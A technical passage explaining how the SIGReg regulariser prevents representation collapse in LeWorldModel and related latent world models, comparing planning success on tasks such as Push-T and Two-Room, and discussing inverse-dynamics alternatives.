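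$$T = \int w(t)\,\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N e^{ith_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 dt ,$$

where $w$ is a weighting function. The average inside the bars is the *characteristic function* of the list, which determines its distribution completely, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the standard bell curve. SIGReg is the average of $T$ over the directions.

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, one-dimensional tests can constrain the whole distribution. The characteristic function of the embeddings $z$ at the vector $tu$ is the average of $e^{itu^\top z}$, which is also the characteristic function of the projection $u^\top z$ at $t$. Every vector has the form $tu$ for some direction $u$, so if all projections match those of the Gaussian, the full distributions match too. With finitely many directions and a finite batch, this holds only approximately.

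SIGReg is stricter than VICReg's variance term. A code that equals 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half has a standard deviation of 1, so VICReg's variance penalty is zero. SIGReg penalises this code because its characteristic function is $\cos t$, which equals −1 at $t = \pi$, while that of a standard normal distribution is about 0.007 there.

The complete loss of LeWorldModel has two terms:

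$$L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $Z$ contains the representations of a batch and $\lambda$ is 0.1 by default. Gradients flow through the target, and there is no EMA copy. A constant code still brings the prediction loss to zero, but it cannot match the bell curve.

The theorem covers an encoder whose SIGReg loss is zero, whereas training settles on a compromise between the two terms. In the two-state environment, with $w(t) = e^{-t^2/2}$ and the integral taken over all $t$, the statistic near $a = 0$ is a constant minus about $1.62a^2$. The prediction loss adds $0.36a^2$, so the total changes by

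$$(0.36 - 1.62\lambda)\,a^2 .$$

A nearly collapsed code therefore grows only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.22. This threshold depends on how an implementation scales the statistic, so it is a poor guide to LeWorldModel's default. VICReg's variance term has no such threshold, because near zero it falls in proportion to $a$, which outweighs $a^2$. *VIScore* (2026) describes VISReg, a regulariser that keeps the Gaussian target but has separate terms for centre, scale and shape. Its scale term retains a corrective gradient near collapse.

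### Planning results and the Two-Room score

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues measured success rates of 96.0% for LeWorldModel, 92.0% for DINO-WM and 78.0% for PLDM, averaged over three training seeds. LeWorldModel also did best on Reacher, while DINO-WM was slightly ahead on Cube. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared LeWorldModel and PLDM over ten seeds with 50 episodes each.

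| Task | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Push-T | 78.1% | 96.0% |
| Reacher | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| Cube | 65.2% | 73.2% |

On Push-T, success stayed above 80% for $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.2 and dropped sharply at 0.5, where the regulariser dominates the prediction loss. Adding an image-reconstruction loss lowered success from 96.0% to 86.0%. Some of the performance comes from *dropout* in the predictor, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training. Without it, success fell to 78%.

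Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, yet it is the only one on which LeWorldModel does worse than both rivals in the comparison by Maes and colleagues. They suggest that the Gaussian target is the cause. The dot's position takes only two numbers to describe, but the encoder has to make this two-dimensional set of states look like a cloud that fills 192 dimensions. It can do so only by bending and folding the set, which may leave the representation poorly structured.

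Their own measurements complicate this explanation. A linear readout recovers the dot's position equally well from LeWorldModel's and PLDM's representations (the correlation is 0.996 for both), so they also suggest that the fault may lie in the predictor or the planner. The two explanations could both be true, because a readout needs only a few directions to find position, while the planner's cost adds up the differences in all 192 dimensions, including those that exist mainly to satisfy the regulariser.

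*CARE-WM* (2026) reports that lowering the regulariser's fixed weight from 0.09 to 0.05 cut the success rate on Two-Room from 83.67% to 61.00%. The best results came from an adaptive weight that falls from 0.09 to 0.005 as the representations approach the Gaussian target. Each setting was tested with a single trained model, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

### What happens without the regulariser

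Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that training LeWorldModel without SIGReg reduced the error of predictions 25 environment steps ahead by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 2 millionths on every task, but made planning worse on all of them.

| Task | With SIGReg | Without SIGReg |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92% | 2% |
| Two-Room | 88% | 40% |
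| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Min and colleagues list these success rates without naming the tasks, so the table's task labels are inferred from the order they use elsewhere. The 55.6% in Reacher's position supports this order, because a single run of 50 episodes can produce only even percentages, and Reacher is the only task on which they re-evaluated the healthy model with five seeds.

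Most of the other figures come from one seed and 50 episodes, so the standard error is about 7 points at a success rate of 40%. The comparison is also unpaired, and Min and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a confirmatory experiment. The differences are too large for sampling error to explain, but their exact sizes are unreliable.

In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) also found that removing SIGReg lowered success on Two-Room, from 85.5% to 28.0%, in 200 episodes for each of three training seeds. They report that random actions succeed in 48% of Cube episodes, the same rate as the collapsed model, so the drop from 74% to 48% on Cube erased the model's whole advantage over random actions. Many Cube episodes start so close to the goal that they require little skill.

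The collapsed encoders retain some information. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trained models on prediction alone and then tried to read the true state from the frozen representations. A small nonlinear network recovered the dot's position almost perfectly on Two-Room ($R^2$ of 0.991, where 1 is perfect), but much less accurately on Push-T ($R^2$ of 0.433). Tiny differences between representations can survive, and a trained readout can magnify them, but the planner uses the distances between representations as they are.

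Extra losses can reduce the damage from removing the SIGReg regulariser, but they don't replace it. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026), a model that kept a contrastive loss reached 14% success without SIGReg and 54% with it. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a model that also learns to choose actions. Removing SIGReg lowered its planning success by 25.3 points on Push-T, but by only 5.3 points on Puzzle and 4.0 on Scene.

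Prediction error can be a poor guide even when the representations are well spread out. For each task, Min and colleagues took 64 starting points with 300 candidate plans each, and ranked the plans by their cost in LeWorldModel. On Reacher, the ranking had a correlation of 0.464 with the true distance from the goal. The correlation rose to 0.975 when they replaced the predicted representation with an encoding of the image that each plan actually led to. On Push-T it rose from 0.193 to 0.631. The encoder had preserved much of the ordering that the predictor lost. On Cube the correlation was near zero either way, so the distances between representations carried almost no information about which plan was better.

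### What a spread-out code can leave out

Suppose the recordings come from two equally common rooms and the agent never crosses between them. A code of 1 for the left room and −1 for the right never changes during a recording, like the number that marked the agent's building in the two-state example, so its prediction loss is zero. Its standard deviation across the data is 1, so the variance penalty is zero too. But the code is the same everywhere in a room, so a planner cannot use it to reach a particular spot.

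With several dimensions, the encoder would have to repeat the same number in each, and VICReg's covariance term would penalise that. With four separate rooms, the encoder can avoid this penalty by using the codes $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which have standard deviation 1 and no covariance, so both VICReg terms are zero. PLDM's term for variance over time would still penalise this code because it doesn't change within a recording, and SIGReg would penalise it because each dimension takes only two values.

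SIGReg does not rule out the same failure in continuous form. If each recording has its own fixed lighting level, the encoder can rescale that level to follow a bell curve across recordings and ignore everything that moves. This one-dimensional code minimises both terms of LeWorldModel's loss. A fixed background pattern with many independent details can fill more dimensions in the same way.

Sobal and colleagues described this weakness in 2022 in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They trained such models on a moving dot in front of visual noise. The models located the dot well when the noise changed at every step and failed when the noise stayed fixed. Maes and colleagues saw a mild version in LeWorldModel, where images decoded from the representation early in training showed mainly slow features. SIGReg acts on each time step separately and does not constrain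 how the representation changes over time.

Qiao and colleagues give a general reason why spread penalties miss such losses. A penalty on the overall distribution of the codes ignores the action behind each transition, so it does not measure whether different actions lead to different predicted states. If the images are varied enough, the codes can be well spread without containing anything about the effects of actions.

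To measure this loss, they ran the same 12 action sequences from each of 100 restored simulator states. In Two-Room, the differences between LeWorldModel's predicted outcomes had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the differences between the physical outcomes. Their method, AVL, raised the correlation to 0.53 by adding action prediction and then training the model to give the same predictions for clean and slightly noisy images.

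Success on clean images changed less, rising from 88.4% to 93.2% on Two-Room and from 73.2% to 78.2% on Cube, and staying about level on the other two tasks. With strong image noise on Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 15.3% of episodes and AVL in 81.5%. However, AVL had trained on milder noise of the same kind, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the action information.

Representations can also lose important differences between objects. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) studied small worlds with irreversible events, such as a cup that slides when pushed gently but can tip over when pushed hard. A small LeWorldModel and a VICReg model had effective ranks between 25 and 32 out of 32 dimensions, but their representations mixed tipped cups with upright ones.

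Hu scored each transition by how far it moved the code, and tested whether this score separated irreversible steps from ordinary ones. For LeWorldModel, the area under the curve was between 0.39 and 0.59 in four worlds (0.5 is chance). The model still reached goals three steps away in at least 96% of trials. With goals 40 steps away, it failed in about half of the cup trials, even when Hu replaced its predictor with the true physics, so the fault was in the distances between codes.

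Hu's alternative, Sense, trains the encoder to pick, from many states, one that comes later in the same recording. Its distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back, and a tipped cup ends up far from an upright one because no recording shows the cup becoming upright again. Sense failed in almost none of the distant cup trials. These worlds are tiny, though, and the test concerns distances. A code can register that a cup has tipped without placing it far from an upright one.

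Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that the two terms of LeWorldModel's loss can both be minimal while the code omits exactly what a controller needs. A simple system shows how. Let the state consist of two numbers, with

$$u' = 1.1u + a, \qquad s' = 0.5s + a ,$$

where $a$ is the action. Left alone, $s$ fades away while $u$ grows by 10% at each step, or more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. An encoder that keeps only $s$ can predict its next value exactly from $s$ and $a$. If $s$ follows a bell curve in the data, rescaling it to variance 1 brings SIGReg to zero as well. A controller that receives only this code cannot stop $u$ from growing.

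Their experiments with a simulated cart and pole gave results between this worst case and a model that works well. For models trained with SIGReg, a standard feedback controller computed from a linear approximation of the learned model never kept the pole upright in ten trials. Planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with the same models, so the encoder had kept enough information for search, though too little for a reliable local approximation.

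Readouts of the state can miss such failures. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four non-collapsed variants on Push-T. They had nearly identical scores for recovering the state, but their planning success differed sharply.

### Predicting the action from two representations

*Inverse dynamics*, which some bisimulation agents use as an extra signal, can also be the main safeguard against collapse. A small network $h$ estimates the action from the representations before and after a step, with the loss

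$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2 .$$

If the encoder is constant, the best $h$ can do is predict the average action, so the loss equals the variance of the actions. Any lower loss requires a representation that varies. In the two separate rooms, a code that records only the room contains nothing about movement within it, so the loss still cannot fall below the variance.

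Ivashkov and colleagues train their model with only the prediction loss and this inverse loss. They first tested it on images of dots whose true positions they knew. When the agent controlled one dot, two directions held almost all the variance of a 64-dimensional code. When it controlled two dots independently, four directions did. The code did not encode the position of a dot that moved randomly, because that position doesn't help to identify the action and would only add prediction error. By the usual measures these codes show dimensional collapse, since most directions have almost no variance, but the remaining dimensions represent what the agent can control.

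On the planning tasks, with five seeds, this model roughly matched the SIGReg version on Two-Room, Reacher and Push-T and beat it on Cube, by 84% to 59%. On Push-T, however, a linear readout recovered the block's orientation less accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.664 compared with 0.931 under SIGReg. The agent moves the block only on contact, so most actions can be identified without knowing its orientation.

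Different actions can also produce the same visible change, which is the main objection to inverse dynamics. A dot against a wall stays put whichever way it pushes into the wall. A two-jointed arm can reach nearly the same posture through many sequences of motor commands. In such cases the two images do not determine the action, so $h$ can only predict an average, and an informative encoder does little better than a constant one. The prediction loss still favours shrinking the representation, and $h$ can compensate by scaling up its inputs.

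Boylan and Hokamp observed this on Reacher, where each transition covers a block of several actions. Models trained with the squared inverse loss succeeded in 68.0%, 11.5% and 13.5% of episodes across three training seeds, and the two low scores came from collapsed models. Ivashkov and colleagues did not have this problem on Reacher, but they tuned the weight of the inverse loss for each environment, whereas Boylan and Hokamp used one weight for all.

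Their remedy changes the task from estimating the action to identifying it among the $N$ actions in the batch. Let $\hat a_i$ be the estimate for transition $i$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij})}, \qquad s_{ij} = -\frac{\|\hat a_i - a_j\|^2}{\tau d_a},$$

where $d_a$ is the number of values in an action and $\tau$ a fixed temperature. As with SimCLR's loss, a constant encoder can do no better than random guessing, which gives $\log N$. With 384 candidates, that is 5.95. The table compares this method with SIGReg, using the same encoder, predictor and planner and three training seeds. Scene is a harder task in which the arm faces a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube.

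| Task | SIGReg | Identifying the action |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Reacher | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Push-T | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Scene | 58.0% | 80.0% |

All three Reacher models avoided collapse. Random actions succeed in about 52% of Scene episodes, so SIGReg's 58.0% is barely better than acting at random. The deficit on Push-T again arises because models trained with either inverse loss encode the block's orientation poorly. In a version of Two-Room with goals 100 steps away, SIGReg reached 17.0%, identification 24.2% and the plain squared loss 28.0%. Identification is therefore more reliable than estimation, but it isn't always better.

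Toso and colleagues estimate a sequence of $H$ actions from only the first and last representations. For linear systems, they prove that if this estimate is exact, the encoder keeps every direction of the state that actions can reach within $H$ steps, including directions in which small disturbances grow. On the cart and pole, the feedback controller that had failed with SIGReg succeeded in all ten trials with this method. A simulated walking robot covered 9.15 metres on average, compared with at most 0.66 metres for the models trained with SIGReg and 14.43 metres when the planner used the true simulator.

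The theorem requires the actions taken from any one state to vary in every direction. Recordings of a skilled operator may not satisfy this. If the operator always takes the same action in a given state, $h$ can predict the action from $z_t$ alone. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) raises a related objection to PLDM's action decoder, which receives both representations and can use such cues without constraining the transition. Delta-JEPA instead estimates the action from the difference $z_{t+1} - z_t$. Even this fails if a recording contains only one action, because the variance of the actions is zero and a constant encoder has a perfect inverse loss.

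Inverse dynamics and spread penalties have different weaknesses, so several models combine them. Qiao and colleagues kept SIGReg and added an action loss. On Two-Room, raising its weight from 0.05 to 5 increased success from 85.2% to 92.8%. On Reacher and Cube, adding the loss lowered success by about four points compared with LeWorldModel. Those differences are about as large as the variation between seeds.
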